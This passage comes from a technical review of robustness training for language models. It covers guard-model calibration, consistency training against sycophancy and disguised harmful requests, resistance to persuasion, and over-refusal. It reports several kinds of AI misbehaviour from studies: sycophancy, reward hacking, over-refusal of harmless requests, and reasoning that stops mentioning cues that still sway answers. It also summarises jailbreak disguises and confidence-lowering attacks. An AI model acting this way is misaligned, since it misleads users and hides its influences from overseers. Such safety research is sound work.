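The most direct evidence links clean performance to the strength of the perturbation. Tamber and colleagues measured clean performance at different strengths, and the retriever's held-out loss rose slightly above the control's at the strongest typo, embedding and insertion settings. Bao and colleagues controlled difficulty by keeping only edited images on which the model answered correctly in three to seven of ten attempts. When they kept only the hardest images, VStar accuracy at that stage was 73.1% instead of 77.3%, which was below the clean-trained control. They did not repeat the general benchmarks for that version, so its effect on them is unknown.

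Keeping some clean data probably helps a little. Liu and colleagues varied the perturbed share from 0% to 100%, and clean scores fell by less than five points throughout. They recommend a share of 50% to 70%, although the results did not change steadily with the share. When Aarnes and Setty removed the original claims from training, the model got eight more of the 879 unedited claims wrong than the version trained on both original and edited claims. But a lack of clean data can't fully explain the loss on clean inputs, because Bao and colleagues' model improved without any.

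Any effect of changing the right answer is mostly conjecture, because none of the studies trained matched models on edits of equal size that differed only in whether they changed it. The model that rejected correct ranges after training on random numbers shows how such edits can teach a bad shortcut. But its performance on unedited claims fell only a tiny amount, and the code models' performance on clean inputs fell slightly more after training on edits meant to preserve the task.

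Reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on its own rewarded answers, was not enough to protect general ability. The model trained on a fixed set of distractions used the same algorithm, and its scores on MMMU and BLINK still fell. Bao and colleagues attribute the difference to their adaptive choice of examples, which is plausible, but the fixed set also contained different images and questions.

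Model size explains little of the pattern. Among the code models, scores on clean inputs fell by about one point for both the 1-billion and the 3-billion-parameter StarCoder, and by 2.4 points for CodeLlama-7B. Aarnes and Setty trained smaller fact-checkers on all six edits but report no clean-trained controls for them, so the smaller models' lower scores are not evidence of a larger drop. Tamber and colleagues' retriever, with only about 110 million parameters, improved on clean benchmarks.

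## Confidence in safety classifiers trained to ignore rephrasing

Accuracy alone is not enough to judge a model when a system acts on the model's confidence as well as its final answer. A guard model, for example, is a classifier that reads a chatbot's responses and gives each one a probability of being safe. A service might show a response that scores 0.95, block one that scores 0.05 and send one that scores 0.55 to a human reviewer. If robustness training shifts these scores, the service may treat many responses differently even if the guard model's accuracy stays the same.

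### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts N predictions into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of predictions that were right:

ECE = Σ (n/N) · |accuracy − confidence|

The sum runs over the bins, and n is the number of predictions in a bin. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with the following results.

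| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 20 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Medium confidence | 30 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| High confidence | 50 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.11. The model is underconfident in the first bin and overconfident in the other two, but the ECE does not show the direction of these errors.

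ECE also doesn't measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The model above got 74 questions right. If it gave every answer a confidence of 0.74, its ECE would fall to zero, but its confidence would no longer help anyone decide which answers to check. AUROC measures this separation. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. If answers in the same bin count as ties, AUROC would fall from 0.59 to 0.50, which is no better than chance.

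The Brier score, another common measure, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). In this example it improves from 0.2025 to 0.1924, so it would not reveal the problem.

### Training guard models on paraphrases

Rewording a response can change whether a guard model classifies it as safe. In one example from *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025), two harmless refusals received very different safety scores: "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" scored 0.98, while "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" scored 0.41.

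Pinneri and Louizos trained six guard models to give paraphrases the same score. A small language model wrote the paraphrases and discarded those it judged to have a different meaning. The training needs no human labels, because the target p̂ for each set of paraphrases comes from the guard model's own scores. Training then minimises the average distance from that target,

(1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|,

where pᵢ is the score of one paraphrase and n is the number of paraphrases.

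A few unusual scores can distort the mean, so the method uses a percentile as the target instead. To choose the percentile, it converts the scores to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and checks whether they are skewed. If a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile. If a few score much lower, it is the 75th. If the scores are roughly symmetrical, it is the 40th, which is slightly cautious. For example, five paraphrases that score 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.70 and 0.90 have a mean of 0.47, but the method sets the target at 0.25, close to the main cluster.

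The label-flip rate is the share of original responses with at least one paraphrase that scores on the other side of the 0.5 threshold. Pinneri and Louizos calculated this rate separately for responses that the model first scored as confidently unsafe, ambiguous or confidently safe, then averaged the three rates. They measured accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of chatbot responses with human safety labels.

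| Guard model | Average label-flip rate (%), before → after | Accuracy (%), before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 50.9 → 18.2 | 68.7 → 72.0 |
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 44.5 → 24.7 | 72.5 → 74.5 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 28.4 → 15.2 | 79.9 → 79.8 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 27.9 → 9.1 | 80.8 → 82.9 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0 → 6.5 | 48.0 → 49.1 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8 → 15.7 | 47.7 → 49.1 |

Accuracy rose in five of the six models, by 1.6 points on average across all six. (ShieldGemma did worse than guessing on this benchmark both before and after.)

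Flip rates improved less evenly than the averages suggest. When Pinneri and Louizos divided the responses only at a score of 0.5, flips became rarer in all six models among responses first scored as unsafe. Among responses first scored as safe, flips became more common in five of the models, rising from 0.8% to 3.6% in ShieldGemma 2B, for example. Training also moved some responses across the threshold, so the groups before and after training differ slightly.

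### Better calibration in four models, worse in two

Pinneri and Louizos report that calibration improved by up to 40%, although they did not train for it. The largest improvement in their tables is about 35%, for LLaMA Guard 1B. They also tried temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the log-odds of every score by a constant T, without changing the model's weights. T is chosen using labelled examples. A T above 1 moves scores towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves them away. The table gives ECE on BeaverTails.

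| Guard model | Original | Temperature scaling | Paraphrase training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 0.287 | 0.181 | 0.186 | 0.120 |
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 0.256 | 0.174 | 0.182 | 0.118 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.090 | 0.073 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.130 | 0.045 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.484 | 0.322 | 0.428 | 0.220 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.484 | 0.385 | 0.444 | 0.237 |

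Paraphrase training raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of both Granite Guardian models and nearly doubled it in the smaller one, although Pinneri and Louizos write that the training maintained calibration. The best temperature (T) for rescaling their scores was close to 1 before training but 0.75 and 0.57 afterwards, so the training had made the models underconfident, with scores too close to 0.5.

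Temperature scaling alone improved calibration slightly more than paraphrase training in LLaMA Guard, and clearly more in ShieldGemma. A developer who has labelled examples and only wants better calibration therefore doesn't need to retrain the model. Combining the two methods gave the lowest ECE in every model except Granite Guardian 2B, where the unmodified model had the lowest.

The paper also claims the reverse, that better calibration makes verdicts more consistent, but the evidence for this is weak. Temperature scaling never moves a score across 0.5, so it cannot change whether a paraphrase flips the verdict. With T = 5, a score of 0.20 becomes 0.43, which moves the response from the "confidently unsafe" group to the "ambiguous" one without changing its label. The flip rate within each group then changes because the group contains different responses.

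### Why smoothing over paraphrases might help

Paraphrases with the same meaning should have the same correct verdict, so any scatter in their scores is error. Suppose three versions of a safe response score 0.98, 0.80 and 0.41. Their squared errors average 0.130. If training moved all three scores to their mean, 0.73, the squared error would be 0.073. The difference, 0.057, is the variance of the original scores. Removing scatter in this way always improves the Brier score, but it doesn't guarantee a lower ECE.

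Averaging scores across paraphrases also can't correct an error that all the paraphrases share. Three versions of an unsafe response that score 0.93, 0.95 and 0.97 would average 0.95. This may be why the simpler targets hardly helped. When Pinneri and Louizos trained on the mean score, average ECE across the six models stayed at 0.273, and training on the median raised it to 0.287. Both also lowered accuracy on average. Only the skew-aware target lowered average ECE, to 0.242.

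A better explanation is that the skew-aware target also changed the overall level of the scores. Training on the mean tended to push scores towards "safe". With the skew-aware target, LLaMA Guard 8B's scores for two versions of a sexist remark about women and computer science fell from 0.94 and 0.90 to 0.44 and 0.40. The two scores were already close before training, so training had changed the verdict. Lower confidence would improve the calibration of overconfident models and worsen that of the Granite models, which were already well calibrated. Higher accuracy also improves an overconfident model's calibration, but LLaMA Guard 1B's accuracy gain of about three points could explain only about a third of its fall in ECE.

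Older evidence suggests some connection between consistency and calibration. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) found in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* that image classifiers were more likely to be badly calibrated on inputs where a small perturbation could easily change the prediction. This makes such inputs a sensible place to look for bad calibration, but it doesn't show that making a model consistent will calibrate it.

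### Unfamiliar styles and imperfect paraphrases

Pinneri and Louizos also tested paraphrases in styles absent from training, including legal language and pirate talk. Flips among confidently unsafe responses fell in all six models, but flips among confidently safe responses rose in three, including Granite Guardian 8B, where they went from 18.9% to 26.9%. The training carried over to new styles, but not reliably enough to assume it works for every kind of response.

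The paraphrases may also change the meaning of the original text. On a standard test of sentence similarity, only 64% of the pairs the filtering model accepted were close in meaning according to human ratings. A stricter cut-off raised this to 92% but rejected most of the genuine paraphrases. If a paraphrase turns a safe response into an unsafe one, training the classifier to give both the same score adds label noise.

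The calibration results come from one benchmark and from classifiers that output a single probability. They are weak evidence that the same effect would occur in a chat model, which writes whole answers and can express confidence in many ways.

### Calibration after ordinary fine-tuning

Ordinary instruction tuning usually makes chat models overconfident. Across six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points and expected calibration error (ECE) by an average of 0.131. The ECE increase ranged from 0.022 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.322 for Gemma 3 4B. Putting the questions in the usual chat format added another 0.027 on average. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that overconfidence grew in every language tested, even those unlikely to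 appear in the tuning data.

*Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) links overconfidence to fine-tuning on facts the model already knows. A robustness study that fine-tunes a model on familiar questions could therefore make it more confident even without the perturbations. A control model fine-tuned on the unperturbed questions would reveal this effect.

Fine-tuning can also change how well confidence ranks answers. *Confident in a Confidence Score* measures this by discarding the least confident outputs first and tracking how much the average quality of the rest improves. It reports 112 worse results and 104 better ones, but these counts need some caution because the paper seems to treat an increase in this measure as better for both confidence and uncertainty scores. For one translation model, the measure changed by +0.209 for token probability, where higher means more confident, and by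 −0.208 for entropy, where higher means less confident. These look like the same improvement, counted once as a gain and once as a loss.

Token probability alone ranked answers better after fine-tuning in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task, including all six on question answering, but worse in four of the six on mathematics. Token probabilities also tended to rise from one epoch to the next, whether or not the output had improved. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model better at ranking its answers while making it more overconfident.

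No study described so far measures the calibration of a general chat model before and after tuning on garbled instructions. The garbling might reduce the overconfidence that instruction tuning causes, or add to it. Measuring ECE and AUROC in Alajrami and colleagues' existing models and controls would be an easy way to find out.

### Label smoothing

Developers can reduce overconfidence by perturbing the targets with label smoothing, which takes a little probability from the correct answer and spreads it evenly over all the options. With four options and a smoothing rate of 0.1, the target for the correct option becomes 0.925 instead of 1, and each wrong option's target becomes 0.025 instead of 0. A model that gives the correct option a probability of nearly 1 then has a higher loss than one that gives it 0.925.

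For a classifier, this is equivalent on average to giving each label a 10% chance of being replaced with one drawn at random from all the options. That fits Khan and Misri's finding that random label errors can leave a model underconfident.

*Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) applied label smoothing at a rate of 0.1 during instruction tuning and tested the models on MMLU. For Gemma2-2B trained on the Tulu3 dataset, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.341 to 0.020, while accuracy fell only from 53.3% to 53.1%. Most of the other improvements were smaller. For instance, ECE fell from 0.134 to 0.094 for Mistral-7B trained on Alpaca.

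Smoothing helped much less in Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues argue that small models with very large vocabularies have trouble concentrating their probability on one token, so they are less prone to overconfidence. Smoothing can only lower confidence, so it would not help an underconfident model such as Granite Guardian after paraphrase training.

### Adversarial training and apparent robustness

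Adversarial training doesn't have a consistent effect on confidence. It can produce confidence so extreme that a model looks more robust than it is. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) showed this with a film review classifier in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. The attack in the table below replaces words until the classifier's prediction changes.

| Version of the classifier | Clean accuracy (%) | Average confidence (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
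|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.0 | 97.1 | 20.4 |
| Standard adversarial training | 88.2 | 97.6 | 26.7 |
| Variant that normalises gradients | 87.9 | 99.97 | 61.1 |
| Ordinary training, scores rescaled | 89.0 | 99.98 | 59.3 |

The last version is the ordinary classifier with a very low temperature. It gives the same verdict as the original on every review but appears almost three times as robust. The attack searches for replacements that lower the model's confidence, and it has almost nothing to guide that search when confidence is always near 100%. Restoring normal confidence removed most of the apparent protection. Robustness tests should therefore include temperature scaling, especially when training has made a model much more confident.

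Standard adversarial training barely changed average confidence in this experiment. *Soften to Defend* (2024) found that it reduced image classifiers' overconfidence on clean pictures, but that their expected calibration error on attacked pictures rose sharply as training continued. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) argues that adversarial training mostly corrects overconfident mistakes and neglects underconfident correct answers. In one example, a small perturbation reduced a network's confidence in a correct answer to 2.3%.

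### Confidence stated in words

A chat model can also state its confidence in text, for example by writing "I am 90% sure". This stated confidence is a different quantity from the probability the model assigns to the answer's tokens, and ordinary training doesn't force the two to agree.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models how likely each option in a multiple-choice question was to be correct. For the instruction-tuned Qwen3 30B, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.19 when they used the probability of the token "true" as its confidence and 0.68 when the model stated a percentage. Across the six models, the stated percentage was 18 points higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own than when the same answer came from the user.

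Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested how perturbations change a language model's stated confidence. Ordinary adversarial edits to film reviews reduced accuracy but lowered stated confidence by at most 5%. This stability is a fault because confidence should fall when a model makes more mistakes.

Attacks aimed at stated confidence had a larger effect. One attack substituted, swapped or deleted words and kept the changes that lowered the model's stated confidence. Across two models and three sets of questions, it lowered stated confidence by 7.6 points on average and changed 42% of the answers that had been right. The most effective attack, a string of words added to the system prompt, lowered one model's average confidence by almost 30 points. As the researchers deleted more words from a question, answers changed more often,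 but average stated confidence changed by less than 15% even when most of the words were gone.

The attacks also widened the gap between stated confidence and token probabilities. A developer therefore needs to test both after robustness training, since a method that steadies a classifier's probabilities may not steady the percentages that a chat model writes. Rewording prompts as a defence can also change stated confidence. In one of Obadinma and Zhu's tests, paraphrasing questions that no one had attacked raised Llama-3-8B's average stated confidence by 24.8 points.

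## Training chat models to ignore misleading cues

A misleading cue leaves a prompt readable but makes a bad response more likely. If a user asks for 2 + 2 and adds "I think it's 5", a chat model may agree, although it would have answered 4 without the remark. Researchers use the term sycophancy for this tendency to agree with a user's mistaken view. Similarly, a model may help with a harmful request it would normally refuse if the user disguises it, for instance as part of a story.

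Consistency training treats both failures as the same problem. If the model responds well to the clean prompt, it can learn to respond the same way when the cue is present. Pinneri and Louizos applied this idea to the scores of safety classifiers, but a chat model has to produce a whole answer. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compares two ways of training chat models for consistency, using four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

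### Matching answers and matching activations

Output matching, which the paper calls bias-augmented consistency training, comes from earlier work by James Chua and others. It has three steps:

1. The model answers a clean prompt, such as "What is 2 + 2? (A) 5 (B) 4".
2. The developer adds a cue to the prompt, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?"
3. The model trains to give its own earlier answer to the prompt with the cue.

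The loss is the ordinary training loss on that answer.

Activation matching, which Irpan and colleagues introduced, uses no target answer. It compares the model's internal vectors on the two prompts. The loss is the average, over tokens t and layers l, of

‖h(t, l, prompt with cue) − h₀(t, l, clean prompt)‖²

Here h is the vector for token t after layer l in the model being trained, and h₀ is the matching vector in the fixed original model. Suppose each vector has two numbers. If the original model gives (1.0, 0.5) on the clean prompt and the model being trained gives (1.4, 0.2) on the prompt with the cue, the squared distance is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. Training lowers this distance, so the model processes the question more as if the cue were absent.

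The comparison covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, because matching every position made training unstable. This shared ending includes the whole question if the cue comes before it, but may be only a closing marker if the cue comes last.

Irpan and colleagues first checked whether matching activations could work. They ran Gemma 2 2B on prompts with a cue and overwrote its activations with those from the clean prompts. This raised the share of questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong answer from 49% to 86%. Training the model to produce similar activations itself raised the share to only 64%, about two-fifths of the gain from overwriting them.

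### Sycophancy and general knowledge

The training questions came from three reasoning and science datasets, and the test questions came from MMLU. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of questions on which the model avoided the wrong answer the user suggested. The second is accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions.

| Model | Untuned | Output matching | Activation matching | Trained on an older model's answers |
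|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.7 / 61.6 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.8 / 52.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 80.0 / 78.7 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 70.3 / 77.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 74.0 / 66.0 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 64.0 / 65.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 79.5 / 82.3 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 73.0 / 79.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 89.2 / 89.1 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 81.4 / 66.4 |

On Gemma 2 2B, activation matching made the model less sycophantic but lowered its MMLU accuracy by 2.4 points. Output matching reduced sycophancy almost as much without that loss. In the three larger Gemma models, both methods raised sycophancy avoidance by about 10 to 12 points, and MMLU accuracy stayed the same or rose by up to 1.9 points.

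Gemini 2.5 Flash had less room to improve, since it already avoided 86% of the wrong suggestions. Activation matching raised that rate by only 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error, and lowered the MMLU score by 2.5 points. Output matching raised the rate by 3.2 points and lowered MMLU by 1.2.

The MMLU gains in the larger Gemma models are hard to interpret. Irpan and colleagues suggest that learning to ignore irrelevant facts may help a model concentrate on relevant ones, or that the training may have prepared the models for multiple-choice questions. A control trained on the clean prompts would help separate these explanations, but they didn't include one. They also chose the learning rate for each method using a combined sycophancy and MMLU score, so a setting that badly damaged MMLU was unlikely to appear in the results.

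Results on a small model did not predict results on the largest one. Irpan and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. They used the model's answer to the clean prompt as the preferred answer and its answer to the prompt with the cue as the rejected one. On Gemma 2 2B, DPO worked best, raising sycophancy avoidance to 72.0% with almost no change in MMLU score. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it made sycophancy worse, lowering avoidance from 86.0% to 73.0%.

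### Whose answers serve as targets

The last column of the table gives the results when the target answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, instead of the model in training. MMLU accuracy fell from 61.0% to 52.8% for Gemma 2 2B and from 90.3% to 66.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cues were the same kind as in output matching, so GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers probably caused the drop.

Training on a target answer teaches the model more than to ignore the cue, especially if another model wrote the answer. Suppose a word in the model's own answer has a probability of 0.9 on the clean prompt and 0.6 when the cue is present. The loss on that word is 0.51, and removing the cue's influence would reduce it to 0.11. A word from another model's answer might have a probability of only 0.05 with or without the cue, for a loss of 3.00. Training then mostly teaches the model to imitate the other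 model's wording and reasoning, including its mistakes. If the other model answered a question wrongly, its answer is also label noise.

Irpan and colleagues call this problem capability staleness. They also describe specification staleness, in which stored answers follow guidelines that the developer has since changed. Fresh answers from the current model avoid both problems if the model already follows the new guidelines.

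Old answers don't always do this much harm. Gemma 2 27B lost no MMLU accuracy after training on GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers, though it didn't become less sycophantic either. In the experiments on harmful requests, the old answers came from the previous generation of the same model family, and MMLU scores were only 0.5 to 1.6 points lower than with fresh answers. The gap between the model that wrote the answers and the model trained on them may matter more than the age of the data.

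A stronger model isn't necessarily a better source of target answers either. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, taught models to misbehave and then applied several kinds of consistency training. One type of misbehaviour was reward hacking, meaning scoring well without doing the task, for example by writing code that passes only the known tests. Replacing some of an 8-billion-parameter model's own target answers with answers from its original, well-behaved version reduced reward hacking further. Answers from a 70-billion-parameter model made the training less effective.

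A model's own answers are also poor training targets if it behaves badly on clean prompts. Some of Africa and Mani's models had learned to confirm whatever answer a user proposed to a mathematics problem. Activation matching raised these models' sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points on average and output matching raised it by 10.0, although the second result varied too much between runs to be conclusive. The same two methods cut reward hacking by 55.2 and 48.5 points. Africa and Mani say their sycophancy results differ from Irpan and colleagues' because their sycophantic models often gave sycophantic answers even to the clean prompts, so training reinforced those answers.

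### Harmful requests and harmless look-alikes

Irpan and colleagues disguised each harmful request in several ways, such as framing it as role-play, adding text to it or surrounding it with a long list of innocent requests. They kept only the cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one, which left 830 to 1,330 training examples per model.

They then tested the models on two sets of disguised harmful requests and two sets of harmless requests that look harmful. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, in per cent, were as follows.

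| Training | Harmful answered: ClearHarm | Harmful answered: WildguardTest | Harmless answered: XSTest | Harmless answered: WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| Output matching | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |
| Activation matching | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers | 11.2 | 13.9 | 82.6 | 87.5 |

Output matching almost eliminated harmful answers on ClearHarm, but it also made the model refuse many more harmless requests. The model answered 75.5% of harmless requests on average after output matching, compared with 88.3% after activation matching and 93.8% before either kind of training. However, activation matching protected the model much less.

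The tests of harmless requests are small, with 86 prompts in XSTest and 105 in WildJailbreak. The two methods differ by only three prompts on XSTest, but the 25-point fall on WildJailbreak after output matching is too large to dismiss because of the small sample. An automatic judge decided whether each response was a refusal, and the researchers agreed with it on 79% of a sample of harmless requests chosen to be difficult.

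Refusals of harmless requests increased less in other models. For Gemma 2 27B, output matching reduced harmful answers on ClearHarm from 71.3% to 3.5%, while the share of harmless requests the model answered fell by less than three points on both tests. Irpan and colleagues attribute part of Gemini's increase in refusals to how they selected the final model, since some other settings gave milder protection with fewer refusals. They also expect that adding harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, paired with helpful answers, to the training data would solve the problem. This is standard practice in safety training, but they did not test it.

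Gemini may also have lost some general knowledge. It scored 85.4% on MMLU after output matching on harmful requests, whereas the untuned model scored 90.3% in the sycophancy experiments. If both tests used the same settings, training the model to refuse disguised requests lowered its MMLU score by almost five points, even though the questions are unrelated to refusals. The paper compares the 85.4% only with the score of the model trained on older answers, which was 84.9%.

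### Different changes behind similar scores

The two methods reduced sycophancy in Gemma 3 4B by nearly the same amount, but the training curves show that they changed the model differently. During output matching, the activations on the two prompts moved further apart, even as the answers became more alike. During activation matching, the loss on the target answers hardly fell. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) found a similar split between output matching and three methods that match different internal quantities. Training with any of those three also lowered the losses of the other two, while output matching mostly lowered only its own loss.

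Irpan and colleagues also noticed a difference in style when they read Gemini's refusals. The model tended to refuse directly after output matching, but after activation matching it more often explained its refusal, or played along with a role without giving any useful information. They suggest that training on specific words makes responses less varied. This is plausible, but they did not measure variety or length.

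Output matching can also stop a model from mentioning a cue that still influences it. The target answer comes from a prompt without the cue, so it never mentions the cue, and training penalises any answer that does. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B, both of which reasoned in writing before answering. They trained the models to ignore an argument for a wrong option, then tested them with that cue and five others.

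In cases where adding a cue switched the answer to the suggested option, both models mentioned the cue much less often after output matching. A control trained on clean data mentioned it about as often as the untuned model, so the change came from the consistency training. This made the models' reasoning less useful for finding out what had influenced these answers. Accuracy on the clean questions did not change significantly, so it did not reveal the problem.

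Some of these answers may have switched by chance, in which case there was no influence to mention. If training removes most of the cues' real influence, chance switches make up a larger share of the remaining switches, and the model mentions the cues less often even if it conceals nothing. But this can't easily explain why GPT OSS 20B mentioned the five untrained cues less often after output matching, since it still followed them about as often as before.

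Imran and colleagues propose matching only how often the model picks the suggested option. Their method samples 128 answers to each prompt and gives each answer to the prompt with the cue a reward of

−(p − p₀)(T − p)

where p is the share of answers that pick the suggested option when the cue is present, p₀ is the share that pick it without the cue, and T is 1 if this particular answer picks it and 0 if not. If p is 0.40 and p₀ is 0.05, an answer that follows the cue receives −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and one that doesn't receives +0.14. The reward ignores the reasoning, so the model can mention the cue freely.

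On the cues not used in training, this method reduced cue-following as much as output matching did in Llama, and more than output matching did in GPT OSS. It didn't significantly reduce mentions of those cues, but it did reduce GPT OSS's mentions of the cue used in training. It needs far more computation per example than output matching, but 64 examples were enough, compared with about 2,000 for output matching.

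### Resistance to persuasion

A user may also argue for a wrong answer over several turns. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tested six models with up to four rounds of persuasion on yes-or-no questions about general facts, medicine and hateful language. They then fine-tuned each model on 400 examples in which persuasion had changed its correct answer. The target response gave the correct answer, named the persuasion tactic and then repeated the answer.

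The table shows the percentage of correct answers that the models kept after persuasion, and the tuned models' accuracy before persuasion. In the last column, the models had to state their confidence with each answer.

| Model | Survived: untuned | Survived: told to resist | Survived: fine-tuned | Tuned accuracy: answer only | Tuned accuracy: with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 | 94.2 | 87.0 |
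| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1 | 39.2 | 13.7 | 98.8 | 97.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.1 | 24.5 | 11.5 | 92.1 | 94.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7 | 72.1 | 79.3 | 91.9 | 79.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.2 | 41.8 | 41.4 | 92.8 | 89.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 33.1 | 59.5 | 63.1 | 92.0 | 81.2 |

Fine-tuning helped three models a great deal and the other three hardly at all. Telling a model in its system prompt to keep its correct answers, without changing its weights, produced most of that benefit in the first three and much more benefit than fine-tuning did in the Llama models.

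Accuracy stayed at 87% or above in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and answer format. The exceptions were Mistral 7B at 79.1% and Qwen 2.5 72B at 81.2%, both when the model had to state its confidence. Qwen 2.5 72B's scores in both formats come from the same tuned version, so the lower score probably reflects the request for confidence more than any difference in training.

Huang, Kwak and An conclude that fine-tuning did not catastrophically damage the models' knowledge. That seems fair, but 87% accuracy still suggests some loss, because each model was tested on questions it had originally answered correctly, so accuracy before tuning should have been close to 100%. The study also used only 100 test questions per model and condition, and it had no control model trained on clean data, so it can't show how much of the loss came from the persuasive arguments.

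### Ignoring too much

Irpan and colleagues worry that a model trained to ignore irrelevant information may learn to ignore relevant information too. Their tests could not show whether this happens, because the user's suggestion in the sycophancy tests was always wrong. The persuasion study has the same gap, because every argument in its training data supported a wrong answer. A model could do well by learning to reject all arguments, including good ones.

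Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user merely disagreed, and how often it corrected a wrong answer when given real evidence. They then used DPO to train models to keep correct answers under pressure.

For Llama 3.1 8B on the fact-checking dataset EX-FEVER, this training reduced unjustified changes by 32.9 percentage points. But it also reduced justified corrections by 53.7 points, or by 48.9 when the user presented the same evidence as a personal opinion. Accuracy on questions without feedback fell by only 7.1 points, so an ordinary benchmark would not have shown most of the damage.

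The damage doesn't always occur. On PopQA, which contains questions about little-known people and things, the same kind of training reduced the model's unjustified changes by 41.9 points and increased justified corrections. Training on both pressure and evidence also removed the loss on EX-FEVER. But the combined training failed to improve both behaviours together in 7 of 16 pairings of model and dataset. Ma and colleagues did not test output or activation matching, which may behave differently.

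The two behaviours also seem to go together in newer models. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time and a trustworthy source's 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions that the model had got wrong, so Opus 5 was less sycophantic but also often failed to adopt useful corrections. System prompts against sycophancy lowered both rates without any fine-tuning.

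How much a model can reason may affect this trade-off. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that sycophancy and self-correction rise and fall together when a model can't finish its reasoning, but not when it can write a full reply. Tests that allow only short answers may therefore exaggerate the trade-off. Irpan and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning switched off, so their results may not hold with reasoning on.

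Consistency training can also teach a response that is right in one situation and wrong in another. Gautam and colleagues used output matching to keep Gemma 3 27B's replies calm when a user repeatedly rejected its answers. Average frustration in its replies to mathematics puzzles fell from 4.50 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 10. But the share of disguised harmful requests that the model answered rose from 49% to 87%, perhaps because it had learned to keep engaging under pressure when it should have refused. Its scores on MMLU and MT-Bench barely changed.

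## Adversarial safety training, over-refusal and lost capability

Consistency training made Gemini 2.5 Flash refuse many harmless requests along with the disguised harmful ones. In adversarial safety training, developers repeatedly search for disguised harmful requests that a model still answers and train it to refuse them. This often has the same side effect. Safety training can also lower scores in mathematics and science, even though those questions are unrelated to refusing. Researchers first debated this kind of side effect in image classifiers, where the problem is easier to state exactly.

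### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training, which Bai and colleagues applied to embeddings, lowers the loss on the most damaging permitted version of each example. Its general objective is

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

where x is an input, y is its correct answer, θ stands for the model's weights and L is the loss. Δ is the set of permitted perturbations δ, such as changing each pixel of a picture by at most 3%.

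Suppose three permitted versions of a cat picture have losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.2. Training on randomly chosen versions would lower the average loss, 0.53, but adversarial training uses only the third version, which has the highest loss. After one update the losses might be 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, making the second version the worst. The method is slow because it has to search for the worst version again at every step.

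### The trade-off in image models

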